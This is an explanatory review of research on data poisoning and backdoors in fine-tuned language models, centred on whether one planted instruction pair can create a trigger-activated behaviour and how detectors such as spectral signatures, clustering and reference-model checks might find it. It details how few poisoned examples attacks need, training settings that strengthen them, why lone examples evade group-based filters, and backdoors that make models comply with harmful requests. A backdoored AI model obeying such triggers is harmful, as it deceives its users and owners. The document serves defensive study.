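# Detecting a Single Planted Backdoor Example in Instruction and Fine-Tuning Data

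## What a single planted example is

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, which is a particular word, phrase or other feature. The model learns this behaviour from training examples that an attacker has written or altered. The target behaviour is whatever the attacker wants the model to do when the trigger appears, such as inserting an advertisement or answering a dangerous request that it would otherwise refuse. Ordinary testing rarely finds the backdoor because the model behaves as usual without the trigger. Most research on finding the responsible training examples assumes that the attacker planted dozens or hundreds of them. Finding the example when there is only one is harder and has been studied much less.

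### How outsiders' text gets into the data

A language model first learns from a huge body of general text. Fine-tuning is a later, much smaller round of training that adapts it to a purpose. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for any such update to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), whether training changes all of them or only a small added set. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on pairs of instructions and responses. Training adjusts the weights to make each response more probable given its instruction. After training on thousands of varied pairs, the model also follows instructions that weren't in those pairs.

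Good pairs are expensive to write, so organisations often turn to crowdsourcing, as Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) noted in *Instructions as Backdoors*. An attacker could also add examples through other sources. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) pointed to a Google model trained on more than a thousand open-source datasets, OpenAI's use of prompts that customers had typed into its website, and Super-NaturalInstructions, an academic collection that invited anyone to submit. An attacker might also get a job as one of the outside contractors that companies hire. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) raise this possibility in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* and add that researchers have studied its practicality less than that of tampering with public web pages.

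How much an outsider can do depends on which part of the example they write. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller, 2024) describes crowdsourcing arrangements in which workers supply only the instruction, only the response, or the response together with the text it is about. A worker who can add words to the prompt but cannot change the response has to attach the trigger to examples whose correct answer already suits the attack, which generally takes more planted examples. A contributor who writes both the prompt and the response can pair the trigger with any response they choose.

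### One pair in 10,000

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on 10,000 instruction and response pairs. Hugging Face's *No Robots*, a public dataset written by skilled annotators, is the same size, with 9,500 pairs for training and 500 for testing. A malicious contributor wrote one of the company's pairs. The other 9,999 are clean, meaning no attacker has touched them. The malicious pair's prompt asks what to plant in a shady flower bed "on a copper teapot morning". Its response gives sound gardening advice, then ends with "Mind the third stair."

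The trigger is the phrase "copper teapot morning" and the target behaviour is the closing sentence. Both are harmless nonsense, and a clean model would almost never produce that sentence. The pair is a single planted example because the data contain no copy or variant of it.

The poison rate, the share of training examples that are planted, is 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%. Xu and colleagues thought it notable that their attack worked at rates as low as 1%, which would be 100 planted pairs in this dataset.

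The attack success rate is the share of test prompts containing the trigger on which the model shows the target behaviour. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the average of a success score over those prompts, and allows scores between 0 and 1 for behaviours that come in degrees, such as rudeness. Here, a response scores 1 if it ends with "Mind the third stair." and 0 if it doesn't. Vaguer targets need a baseline, because a model trained without planted examples can also produce them. Raghuram and colleagues trained a small model to call film reviews positive whenever the phrase "tell me seriously" appeared at the end. The attack success rate was 99.23%, but a model they fine-tuned without any planted examples scored 9.87% on the same test because it sometimes misjudges reviews.

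An attacker also wants the model to stay good at everything else. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives the example of a small model that answers questions about capital cities and ignores wrong suggestions from the user, unless the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it agrees with whatever the user suggested. Its accuracy on prompts without the trigger stays at about 0.88, so an owner who checked only that accuracy would not notice the backdoor.

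A detector's recall is the share of planted examples that it flags, its precision is the share of flagged examples that are planted, and its false positive rate is the share of clean examples that it flags by mistake. Wan and colleagues tried a simple filter that discards the examples the model predicts worst, using a training set of roughly 5,000 examples, 100 of them planted. Removing 6.3% of the data caught half of the planted examples, which is a recall of 50% and a precision of about one in six. The same cut in the copper teapot dataset would discard 630 pairs, at most one of them planted. With only one planted pair, recall on any one dataset is either 0 or 100%, so a figure such as 80% only makes sense across many trials, each with a different planted pair.

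A detector can measure a single example's embedding and its gradient. An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent a text, and similar texts have embeddings that lie close together, so the planted pair's embedding may well lie among those of the other gardening questions. A gradient is the direction and size of the change that one example would make to the model's weights. Filters such as *GradSentry* (2026) use gradients, on the idea that an example teaching something unusual should change the weights in an unusual way.

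### Seen once, seen ten times, or written a hundred ways

"One planted example" can describe quite different experiments. Training updates the model's weights after each small batch of data, and a complete pass through the data is called an epoch. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned for one epoch with batches of 32. On 10,000 pairs, that makes 313 updates. The planted pair is used in only one of them, where its gradient is averaged with those of the clean pairs in the batch.

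If the company trains for ten epochs instead, the file on disk is the same, but the model trains on the planted pair ten times. In one of Wan and colleagues' experiments, with 100 planted examples, the attack success rate rose from 21.4% after two epochs to 92.8% after ten. Accuracy on ordinary examples rose much faster, so stopping early would have lost only 4.5% of it. These results don't give a success rate for a single planted example, but they do mean that a count of planted examples is hard to interpret without the number of epochs.

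Repeating an example within the file differs from training for more epochs, at least for the defender. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) inserted email addresses and phone numbers into fine-tuning data between 1 and 50 times each and trained for three epochs, so the model was trained on a secret with "one copy" three times and a secret with 50 copies 150 times. Five copies over two epochs have much the same effect on the model as one copy over ten, but a defender can find the five identical copies with a text search, while extra epochs don't change the data.

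In the attack that most of the literature studies, the attacker writes many different prompts that share a trigger. For example, 100 pairs about gardening, tax, cookery and train times might all contain "copper teapot morning" and end with the sentence about the stair. Everything else varies, so the phrase is by far the best predictor of the closing sentence. Repeating one pair 100 times provides no such variation, so the closing sentence could just as well go with shade, flower beds or questions of about that length as with the phrase.

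The variety of planted examples affects the attack even when there are many of them. Wan and colleagues kept the number of planted examples at 756 and changed how many kinds of task they came from, then tested whether the trigger disrupted tasks absent from training. When the examples came from only two tasks, the trigger lowered the model's scores by 10.6 points, only slightly more than the 8.1 points that an unpoisoned model lost. When they came from 36 tasks, the loss was between 42.9 and 46.0 points. A single example has the least variety possible, but it also gives group-based detectors no cluster or repeated feature to find.

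### A backdoor or a memorised answer

A model trained on the shady-bed question ten times may memorise the answer. Given the same question word for word, it repeats the gardening advice and adds "Mind the third stair." This can look like a successful attack if the only test prompt is the planted one.

The usual definition of memorisation is strict. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, count a passage as memorised if the model, given the words just before it, reproduces the training text exactly. They found that memorisation rises steeply in the first few epochs of fine-tuning, often before the model performs best on the task. The number of epochs seems to matter more than dataset size. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports near-perfect memorisation after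 16 epochs in experiments on long worked solutions, whether the training set held 200 or 3,200 examples.

A backdoor has to work on prompts the model has never seen. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) define this formally in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*. An attack succeeds if the trained model gives the attacker's chosen output on a randomly drawn ordinary input with the attacker's modification applied, with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small permitted failure rate, while its errors on unmodified inputs stay limited. They prove that one example can be enough for models much simpler than a language model, but whether the result carries over to language models is a separate question. The guide to attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, similarly distinguishes targeted poisoning, which changes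 the model's output on a few chosen inputs, from backdoor poisoning, which affects any input that contains the trigger.

To test the copper teapot model, a tester can ask it about tax returns, bicycle repair and the French Revolution, with the trigger phrase somewhere in each question. If the stair appears, the model has a backdoor. If it appears only after the original gardening question, the model has memorised an answer, and the attacker has gained very little, since no other user is likely to type that question. A third set of prompts should leave the phrase out, or use a similar one such as "brass kettle evening", to check that the model has not started ending everything with the stair. Souly and colleagues include such near-miss triggers in their tests. Models can be quite sensitive to the exact wording of the trigger. When Raghuram and colleagues cut "tell me seriously" down to "seriously",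 the attack success rate fell from 99.23% to 20.94%.

Memorisation isn't guaranteed either. Noor and colleagues prompted each model with the text that had preceded the secret in training, which makes recall about as easy as a test can. Two of their four models reproduced at least half of the secrets only once there were ten copies in the data, one needed 50 copies, and the last never reproduced half. The models had only one or two billion parameters and trained at a low learning rate, so a larger or more aggressively trained model could well need fewer copies. Still, the models mostly failed to reproduce secrets that occurred once, and reciting a secret from its own context is easier than carrying a behaviour over to new prompts.

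Models memorise clean examples as readily as planted ones, so proof that a model has memorised a pair is only weak evidence that the pair was planted.

### What the defender has to work with

Li and colleagues observe that defenders usually know neither the trigger nor which examples are planted. Defenders' situations otherwise differ considerably, so a method that works in one may be useless in another.

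Some defenders have only the data. A company that has just received 10,000 instruction-response pairs from a contractor can read, search and compare them, and can reject a pair before training. If it also has the base model, meaning the model before fine-tuning, it can compute embeddings and gradients and check what probability the model assigns to each response.

Other defenders have the trained model. A company that did its own fine-tuning also has the data and can retrain with some of the pairs left out. Somebody who downloads a finished model generally has no data to inspect. Khilar's defender is in roughly that position, with the suspect weights, the base model and a handful of clean fine-tuned models for comparison. Such a defender can hope to recover the trigger, but finding the pair that planted it requires the dataset.

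The last possibility is that somebody has already seen the model misbehave. NIST uses the term "poison forensics" for tracing an attack on a deployed model back to the training examples responsible. This would be almost trivial for the copper teapot model, because a text search for "Mind the third stair." would find the planted pair. The fixed sentence makes this example easier than a real case. If the target behaviour were a slight slant in answers about some politician, there would be no string to search for.

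These positions lead to five rival approaches: comparing the examples with each other, reading each one for suspicious content, scoring the effect each would have on the model, tracing a bad output back to its source, and testing trained models to narrow the search. The approaches differ on whether one example is enough to create a backdoor, whether anyone can judge that example without others like it, and whether the search raises too many false alarms to check.

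## Whether one example can create a working backdoor

A mathematical proof shows that one planted example is enough to backdoor very simple models. The evidence for language models is less direct, because published attacks usually plant at least five or ten examples and often hundreds. Attacks at the low end of that range work inconsistently, which suggests that a single example would usually fail in ordinary fine-tuning, though it might succeed when training is more aggressive.

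### The proof for linear classifiers

Earlier proofs assumed an attacker who knew every other training example. Peinemann and colleagues explain that this makes the task fairly easy. The training gradient is a sum with one term per example, so an attacker who knows the other terms can choose the last one to get the sum they want. In Peinemann and colleagues' own proof, the attacker never sees a clean example and knows only general facts, such as how many examples there are, how large they can be and which training method the defender uses.

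The simplest case is a linear classifier, which sorts inputs into two classes, +1 and −1. Each input is a list of numbers, x, and the model has a list of weights, f, of the same length. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products to get a score, written fᵀx. It answers +1 if the score is zero or more, and −1 otherwise. Training looks for the weights that minimise

½‖f‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − y fᵀx)

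where y is the correct answer for each example. The first term penalises large weights. The second adds a cost for every example whose score isn't on the correct side of zero by at least 1.

The attacker picks a random direction, places one example at distance r from the origin in that direction, and labels it +1. To activate the backdoor later, the attacker adds B times the planted example to any input. Peinemann and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the trained model answers +1 to every clean input altered in this way, provided that

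r > ½ (nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

The quantities are:

- n, the size of the training set.
- R, a limit on the length of the clean examples. None lies further than R from the origin.
- τ, a number between 0 and 1 that limits how closely any clean example lines up with the attacker's direction. At 0 they are all at right angles to it. The attacker sets τ just high enough that a random direction will probably respect the limit for all the clean examples at once.
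- C, the weight that training puts on fitting the examples, as opposed to keeping the weights small.
- B, a limit on the model's scores, which all lie between −B and B on clean inputs. It doesn't appear in the bound, but it sets the strength of the trigger.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose training has finished and the planted example still scores below 1. It then still contributes to the gradient, pushing the weights towards itself with strength Cr². The clean examples can push back with a combined strength of at most CnτRr, and the penalty on large weights adds less than 1. Once r exceeds the bound, the planted example's push is larger than these two combined, so the weights could still improve and training can't have finished. The planted example must therefore score at least 1. Adding B times that example to an input raises the input's score by at least B, and no clean input scores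 below −B, so the resulting score is never negative.

For a large dataset, the bound is close to nτR, so the required length grows at least in proportion to the number of examples. With 10,000 examples of 1,000 numbers each, a random direction stays within a limit of τ = 0.15 about 98% of the time, and the planted example must then be more than 1,500 times as long as R. A defender could find such an example by sorting the data by length.

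If the attacker knows a direction that the clean data don't use, such as a pixel that is black in every image, then τ is zero and the bound shrinks to r > 1/√C. The bound no longer depends on the size of the dataset, and there is no longer a small chance of failure. Peinemann and colleagues also prove that the poisoned classifier then treats clean inputs exactly as an unpoisoned one would. They checked this by adding a column of zeros to the clean data and planting an example that used the column. The clean and poisoned models gave the same predictions, to two decimal places, on 100 test inputs.

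### From the proof to text

Peinemann and colleagues extend the result to ReLU networks, which pass an input through several layers of weights and replace negative numbers with zero between layers. This proof also assumes that the layers are very wide, that training moves the weights only slightly from their random starting values, and that the attacker knows a limit on how sharply the output changes near the planted example. It relies on the fact that multiplying the input to these networks by ten multiplies the output by ten, so a large enough scaled-up copy of the planted example outweighs whatever input the attacker adds it to.

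In experiments, planted examples much smaller than the bounds require still worked. The team poisoned classifiers for spam, phishing websites, forest types, handwritten digits and small photographs, with training sets of 1,000 to about 50,000 examples. One planted example was enough to make each classifier give the attacker's answer to every altered test input. For the spam and photograph datasets, the planted example was no longer than the longest clean one. The trigger for the photographs was about four times that length, so an attack that is inconspicuous in the training data can still stand out when someone uses it.

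The long example that the general bound calls for is an obvious outlier, and in a linear classifier it would also have a very large gradient. An example in an unused direction can be of ordinary length, so a filter based on length would miss it. No other example has any component in that direction, but a defender would have to think of looking there. Detection is harder in text because many clean examples also contain a name or phrase that occurs nowhere else. Peinemann and colleagues didn't study whether defenders could detect their attack, but they conjecture that text and video offer so many plausible directions that a random one might get past a standard outlier filter.

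The phrase "copper teapot morning" is roughly the textual version of an unused direction, since none of the 9,999 clean pairs contains it, but the comparison is imperfect. An attacker chooses words and can't make the resulting embedding ten times longer at will. Language models also rescale their internal numbers at almost every layer, so the method of overwhelming the input doesn't carry over. The theorem for linear classifiers describes training that continues until no improvement is possible, whereas a company that fine-tunes for one epoch uses the planted pair in a single update.

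Peinemann and colleagues cite other attacks that needed only one planted item, but these are less similar to fine-tuning attacks than they seem. Three papers report that one planted document was enough to backdoor a retrieval system, which looks up passages for a language model to use, with success rates from 28% to 100%. Judging by its title, at least one of these papers puts the document in the collection that the system searches, so the attack can succeed without anyone training on the document. Another paper used one planted image against transfer learning, in which a developer adapts an existing image model to a new task, and succeeded every time. That attack targeted one particular test image, so it had no trigger that would work on other inputs.

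### How many examples fine-tuning attacks have needed

Souly and colleagues varied the number of planted examples and the amount of clean data separately. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless three trigger words followed them. The training sets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Attack success depended almost entirely on the number of planted examples rather than the poison rate.

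If the poison rate barely matters, one planted example in 10,000 isn't much weaker than one in 1,000, so a rate of 0.01% isn't low enough by itself to dismiss the example. Whether one example is enough is still unknown, and the measured thresholds are well above one. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service to switch from English to German when it saw the trigger. At their standard settings, it took between 50 and 90 planted examples to push the attack success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In pretraining, the initial training on general text, 250 planted documents produced a backdoor in models of every size tested, but 100 did not.

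They also fitted curves to their results. For a dataset of 10,000, the Llama curve gives an attack success rate of about 86% with 50 planted examples, 55% with 20 and 11% with 10. Extrapolating it to a single planted example gives 0.03%, but that figure is probably unreliable. The matching curve for GPT-3.5 reaches 80% at about 35 planted examples, well before the experiments did, so the curves can be off even where there are data to check them.

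Tan, Huang and Li (2025) found a similar threshold with a different attack in *The 'Sure' Trap*. They planted between 5 and 250 examples in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000. Each paired a harmful request and a one-word trigger with a response of only "Sure". Two Llama models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, learned to open with "Sure" on nearly every new triggered request once there were 20 to 50 planted examples. Getting the models to go on to give a harmful answer took more planted examples. The smaller model's rate of harmful answers levelled off at around 80% beyond about 50 planted examples. GPT-3.5-turbo also learned to say "Sure" but stopped there without answering the request.

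The results most favourable to an attacker come from *AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), which mixed planted examples with 1,000 clean ones. One task used the trigger "fast food" to make the model recommend McDonald's, and the other used a trigger to make it describe McDonald's as a famous AI company. The paper compared five ways of writing the planted examples, and the table shows the lowest and highest attack success rates among them.

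| Model | Recommends McDonald's, 10 planted | Recommends McDonald's, 50 planted | Calls it an AI company, 10 planted | Calls it an AI company, 50 planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52–61% | 58–78% | 25–41% | 90–98% |
| Mistral-7B | 36–50% | 71–95% | 41–84% | 86–100% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 30–37% | 60–73% | 13–69% | 23–63% |

Ten planted examples clearly had an effect, but the recommendation figures overstate it. Many unpoisoned models would mention McDonald's when asked about fast food, so some of those successes would have happened anyway. The AI company claim is better evidence because a clean model should almost never make it. Those figures are noisy, though. Many are exact multiples of 1/51, which suggests a test of about 51 prompts and a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points. One attack on Qwen did slightly worse with 50 planted examples than with ten.

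The target behaviour may explain part of the gap between these results and the thresholds near 50. Tan and colleagues' attack had to overcome a model's training to refuse harmful requests, but that training doesn't discourage praising a restaurant chain or ending an answer with "Mind the third stair." It doesn't discourage switching to German either, yet GPT-3.5 needed at least 50 planted examples to learn that reliably, so the target behaviour can't be the whole explanation.

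Some attacks fail even with many planted examples. *AutoBackdoor* describes an attempt to make a model recommend "strong accept" for any scientific paper containing a trigger. Direct training on this task gave an attack success rate below 23%, even at a poison rate of 50%. The success rate reached 56% only when the model first learned to write ordinary reviews. *AutoBackdoor* suggests that the length of the scientific papers may have weakened the trigger.

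### Why one example might fall short

A lone planted example gives the model fewer updates than a group of 50 does, and it provides no variety. The experiments give some idea of how much each difference matters.

Souly and colleagues found that when each batch contained more planted examples, the model needed more of them in total for the attack to work. They suggest that a model has to take a certain number of successive steps on planted data before it learns the behaviour. In one test, they trained a partly pretrained model on batches of 1,024 planted examples, and the backdoor was strong after four updates. A single example trained for ten epochs gets more updates than that, but each of those four updates averaged across 1,024 different texts with the same trigger and included no clean data.

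Dilution by clean examples in the same batch can't fully explain the higher thresholds. The GPT-3.5 experiments used a batch size of one, so each planted example had its own update, but the backdoor still required 50 or more of them.

The number of planted examples needed depends heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move in each update. With 1,000 training examples, GPT-3.5 needed 90 planted examples to pass 80% at the lowest learning rate that Souly and colleagues tried, but only 20 at a rate 16 times higher. An even higher rate might reduce the number further, though at some point the model would start to lose its other abilities.

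A single example's position in the training order could also matter. When Souly and colleagues put 20 planted examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, the backdoor partly survived the clean training that followed. Putting the same 20 at the end had little effect, which the team could not explain. Further training on 100,000 clean examples removed nearly all of the backdoor, however many planted examples had come before. Many companies also lower the learning rate during training, so a planted pair that came late would change the weights less. Two runs on the same file could therefore give different results because the data were shuffled differently.

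Lack of variety may be the bigger obstacle. Tan and colleagues found that with few planted examples, how often their models said "Sure" without the trigger varied widely from run to run. The rate settled near zero only at around 50 to 100 planted examples. The problem was worse when the trigger was the common word "make" than when it was "xylophone". The models trained on few planted examples had learned the target behaviour before learning when to use it. That is a general shift in how the model answers rather than a backdoor, and an owner would be much more likely to notice it.

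One planted pair could fail to create a working backdoor in several ways. The pair might have no effect on the model. The model might memorise the answer to that one gardening question, although Noor and colleagues' results suggest that a small model often wouldn't. Or it might become slightly more likely to mention the stair in answers about gardens, however the question is worded.

The effect of model size is harder to judge. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, and the models in these experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026. But Souly and colleagues found roughly the same threshold in pretraining for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and Tan and colleagues saw little difference between 1 and 8 billion in fine-tuning. If size lowers the threshold, the effect is too weak to see in these ranges.

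### What this means for a search

How hard to look for a lone planted example depends on how the model will be trained. A company that fine-tunes for one epoch at a modest learning rate probably faces little risk from one pair in 10,000, at least if the attacker's aim is to break down refusals. The thresholds near 50 may not apply to a model trained for ten epochs at a high learning rate. The defender usually controls these settings, so using fewer epochs or a lower learning rate is a simple precaution to take even before searching the data.

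The same evidence also helps a defender whose filter has caught most of a larger group. If 50 examples would have produced a backdoor and the filter removes 49, the remaining one may well be harmless. The *AutoBackdoor* results suggest that relying on this too heavily is risky, because leaving ten behind could still give the attacker a useful success rate.

If one example does work alone, the linear proof suggests that it must push the model unusually hard or in a direction that the clean data don't. Either would show up in the example's own gradient, so a defender wouldn't need a second planted example for comparison. Whether this holds for language models is unknown. A defender can't find out by training on the suspect pair alone, because *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that planted examples which fail by themselves can succeed once clean data are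 mixed in.

In the missing experiment, researchers would plant one pair among 10,000 clean ones and vary the model size, number of epochs and learning rate. Existing work comes close but does not do this. For example, *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that take images as well as text. Its main experiments plant 1,500 examples in 3,000, and its lowest poison rate, 0.1%, would still mean three examples.

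Each combination of settings would need many runs, with a different planted pair and a different shuffle each time. If 60 runs produced no backdoor, the researchers could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 5%. Every run would need the same checks for near-miss triggers and memorisation as the copper teapot model, and a model trained without the planted pair would be the baseline. Another useful comparison would be between one pair seen for ten epochs and ten varied pairs seen once each. The model would train on planted data ten times in both cases, so any difference would come mostly from variety.

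The compute needed is modest. Li and colleagues report that fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on their small datasets took about five and a half minutes on one A100, a common data-centre chip. At that rate, 60 runs on 10,000 pairs each would take roughly 50 hours on that chip.

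## Finding poisoned examples by their similarity to each other

Group-based methods compare training examples with each other to find a cluster or a recurring feature. They work without knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour, and some find every planted example when the dataset contains hundreds of them. A single planted example doesn't form a group, so most of these methods would leave it in the data or remove it only along with many clean examples.

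### Why repetition exposes an attack

Variety makes a large group of planted examples effective, but it also makes the group easier to detect. The trigger and the target behaviour stay the same while everything else changes, so a detector can look for what otherwise unrelated texts share.

Making the pattern fainter doesn't help the attacker much. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) argue in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* that a trigger has to be easy to learn, because otherwise the attack fails or needs more planted examples. They conclude that stronger attacks are easier to detect. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) similarly argue in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* that training amplifies whatever helps to predict the answer, so a model that has learned the backdoor should represent planted examples differently internally from clean ones.

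The best results support this reasoning. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) presents GraCeFul, a filter that found all 500 planted examples in a set of 5,000 trivia questions and flagged no clean ones. Such a filter could stop an attack that needs hundreds of examples.

### The direction of greatest spread

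Tran and colleagues' method, spectral signatures, dates from 2018 and was designed for image classifiers. It works on one label at a time:

1. Train a model on the untrusted data.
2. Take the embedding of every training example with that label from one of the model's later layers, and subtract the average embedding.
3. Find the direction along which the embeddings vary most.
4. Score each example by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
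5. Remove the highest scorers and retrain. The number to remove is 1.5 times the largest number of planted examples that the defender thinks likely.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on small photographs, with 5,000 clean images per label and 250 or 500 planted ones added to a single label. In most runs it removed all of the planted images or all but a few. The method is still in use, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models trained on program code.

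Instruction data have no labels, so a defender would run the procedure on all 10,000 pairs together. Suppose the planted pair's embedding lies at distance d from the mean. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so in a dataset of n examples, this pair adds about d²/n to the variance along the line from the mean to its embedding. Step 3 picks this line only if the added variance exceeds the largest variance of the clean data in any direction.

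In units where this largest natural variance is 1, the condition is d²/n > 1. With 10,000 pairs, d has to exceed about 100. A group of k planted pairs in the same place adds roughly k times as much variance, so the threshold for d falls to about √(n/k), or about 10 for 100 planted pairs.

Tran and colleagues prove a stricter condition. The method separates planted from clean examples if

d² ≥ 6σ²/ε

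where d is now the distance between the average planted example and the average clean one, σ² is a limit on the variance within each group, and ε is the poison rate. Setting σ to 1 gives the right-hand column below.

| Planted pairs in 10,000 | Distance needed to set the top direction | Distance the proof requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 245 |
| 10 | 32 | 77 |
| 100 | 10 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 7.7 |

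Both columns are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of planted pairs. The proof requires about two and a half times the distance because it guarantees almost complete separation, and Tran and colleagues call its constants somewhat arbitrary. Their version for finite datasets also requires a minimum number of examples, which grows in proportion to 1/ε and to the length of the embedding. With one planted example, 1/ε equals the size of the dataset, so the minimum is many times larger than the dataset and the guarantee can't cover that example at any distance.

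Their published figures allow a rough check of the simpler threshold. In one experiment they labelled pictures of planes as birds. If there were 500 planes and 5,000 birds, the reported shift in the average implies that the planes were about 68 units from the birds. That is about four times the birds' standard deviation in the direction where they vary most, just above the threshold of 3.5 standard deviations for that mixture. A single plane at the same distance would have added only 0.3% to the birds' variance in that direction, and it would have had to be about 17 times as far away to determine the direction of greatest variance.

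When the planted pair doesn't set the top direction, an ordinary difference between examples does, such as answer length. The highest scores then go to clean pairs with unusually long or short answers, and the planted pair is removed only by accident. If the planted pair did lie at a distance of 100 from the average, the defender wouldn't need the method, because sorting by that distance would already put the pair near the top. In an embedding of 4,096 numbers where no direction has a variance above 1, clean examples lie at a typical distance of 64 or less.

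Training also does less to make a lone example detectable. Tran and colleagues found that their method fails on raw images because the signal is too weak until the model has learned to amplify it. More planted images escaped the filter when the model learned the backdoor poorly. In one run with 250 planted images, the attack success rate was only 74.2% and 57 of the images survived the filter. None survived in the runs with the same number of planted images and a success rate above 98%. If a model has barely learned from a single planted pair, training will probably do little to separate that pair's embedding from the others.

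A defender could lower the threshold by running the procedure on small subsets. In a subset of 100 pairs, a single planted example needs a distance of only about 10 to reach the threshold. But each subset has a top scorer even when all its pairs are clean, so removing the top scorer from each of 100 subsets would discard 100 pairs, at most one of them planted.

### Forcing the data into two clusters

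Another method from 2018 is activation clustering, which Chen, Carvalho and colleagues describe in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. They train a model on the untrusted data and record the output of its last hidden layer for each example. They compress these outputs to fewer numbers, then divide the examples with each label into two clusters using k-means, an algorithm that searches for the division with the smallest total squared distance between examples and their cluster centres. In tests on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, the planted examples nearly always ended up in a different cluster from the clean ones.

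However, k-means always returns two clusters, even if every example is clean. With one planted pair among 10,000, giving that pair its own cluster reduces the total by about d². Cutting the clean data in half across their widest direction reduces it by about 0.64 × n, or 6,400, if the data follow a bell curve with a variance of 1 in that direction. Isolating the planted pair therefore saves more only if d exceeds about 80. With 100 planted pairs in the same place, d must exceed about 8. At ordinary distances, k-means splits the clean data and puts the planted pair in one half with thousands of clean pairs.

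The method then has to decide whether either cluster is suspicious. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues offer three tests, and a lone planted pair would probably pass all of them:

- Relative size. They found that clean data tend to split into two clusters of similar size, so a defender can treat a cluster as planted if it is much smaller than the other. An even split raises no alarm.
- Separation. A measure called the silhouette score is high when two clusters are compact and far apart. Two halves of the same clean data would score low.
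- Retraining. The defender trains a new model without one of the clusters and checks whether it assigns the missing examples their original labels. For thousands of clean examples and one planted one, it mostly would.

These tests would be right that the data contain no planted group.

GraCeFul clusters examples by their gradients instead of their embeddings. For each example, it computes the gradient of the model's final layer, which turns internal numbers into word probabilities. A frequency transform, similar to the one used to compress photographs, then separates the broad patterns in that gradient from the fine detail. GraCeFul keeps 1/64 of the result and compresses it to 32 numbers. It groups the examples into two clusters by the similarity of these numbers and discards the smaller cluster without testing whether it is suspicious.

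In principle, GraCeFul could catch a lone planted example. It uses hierarchical clustering, which typically starts with every example in its own cluster and keeps merging the most similar clusters until two remain. A sufficiently isolated example could end up alone in one of those two clusters, and GraCeFul would then discard only that example. But GraCeFul clusters the examples after compressing each to 32 numbers, which keeps the directions in which the dataset varies most. An example at distance d along a direction that no other example shares adds only d²/n to the variance of a dataset of n examples, so that direction may well be lost in the compression. The planted example would also have to be more isolated than every unusual clean example.

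### Dense regions and leftover points

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2022) introduced CUBE for text classifiers in *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*. According to Wu and colleagues, it trains the model on the suspect data for one epoch, clusters the examples by their final hidden states, treats the outliers as planted, and retrains on the rest. CUBE doesn't fix the number of clusters in advance.

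CUBE's clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, looks for regions where many examples lie close together. The minimum cluster size is always at least two, so a single planted example can't form its own cluster. If its embedding lies among those of other gardening questions, HDBSCAN puts it in their cluster and it stays in the data.

If the planted pair's embedding lies far from any dense region, HDBSCAN labels it as noise, a point that belongs to no cluster. The pair then stays in the dataset unless the defender discards all noise points, which also removes every clean pair unusual enough to be labeled as noise. CUBE seems to discard noise points, which would make it one of the few group-based methods with a reasonable chance of removing a lone planted example.

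CUBE discards a lot of clean data, though. In *GradSentry*'s tests on the trivia dataset, it found all 500 planted examples but also discarded roughly 1,500 of the 4,500 clean ones, so only about a quarter of the examples it flagged were planted.

Discarding so much data still doesn't guarantee that CUBE removes small groups. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) tested it on a film review dataset with a poison rate of 0.3%, or about 21 planted examples in 6,920. CUBE reduced the success rate of one attack only from 85.1% to 82.3%, and that of the strongest attack from 95.6% to 92.2%. It must have left enough of the planted examples to keep the backdoors working.

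### Comparing the responses

The methods so far rely on a model's internal numbers. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes RFTC, which instead compares the text of the responses, since a backdoor in a text generator often produces the same words each time.

RFTC begins by giving each prompt to a small reference model from another source. It splits the training response into sentences and calculates what share of each sentence's two-word sequences also appears in the reference model's answer. The response gets the score of its lowest-scoring sentence, and any response below 10% counts as suspicious.

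This reference check doesn't need other planted examples. A reference model asked about a shady flower bed might recommend ferns and hostas, but it would be unlikely to write "third stair". The closing sentence would score close to zero, and RFTC would mark the pair as suspicious. However, in a test on 10,000 translation pairs, the reference check alone also flagged about 15% of the clean ones. The false-positive rate would probably be higher on instruction data, because two good answers to a gardening question can use quite different words. Chen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is harder to apply to open-ended tasks.

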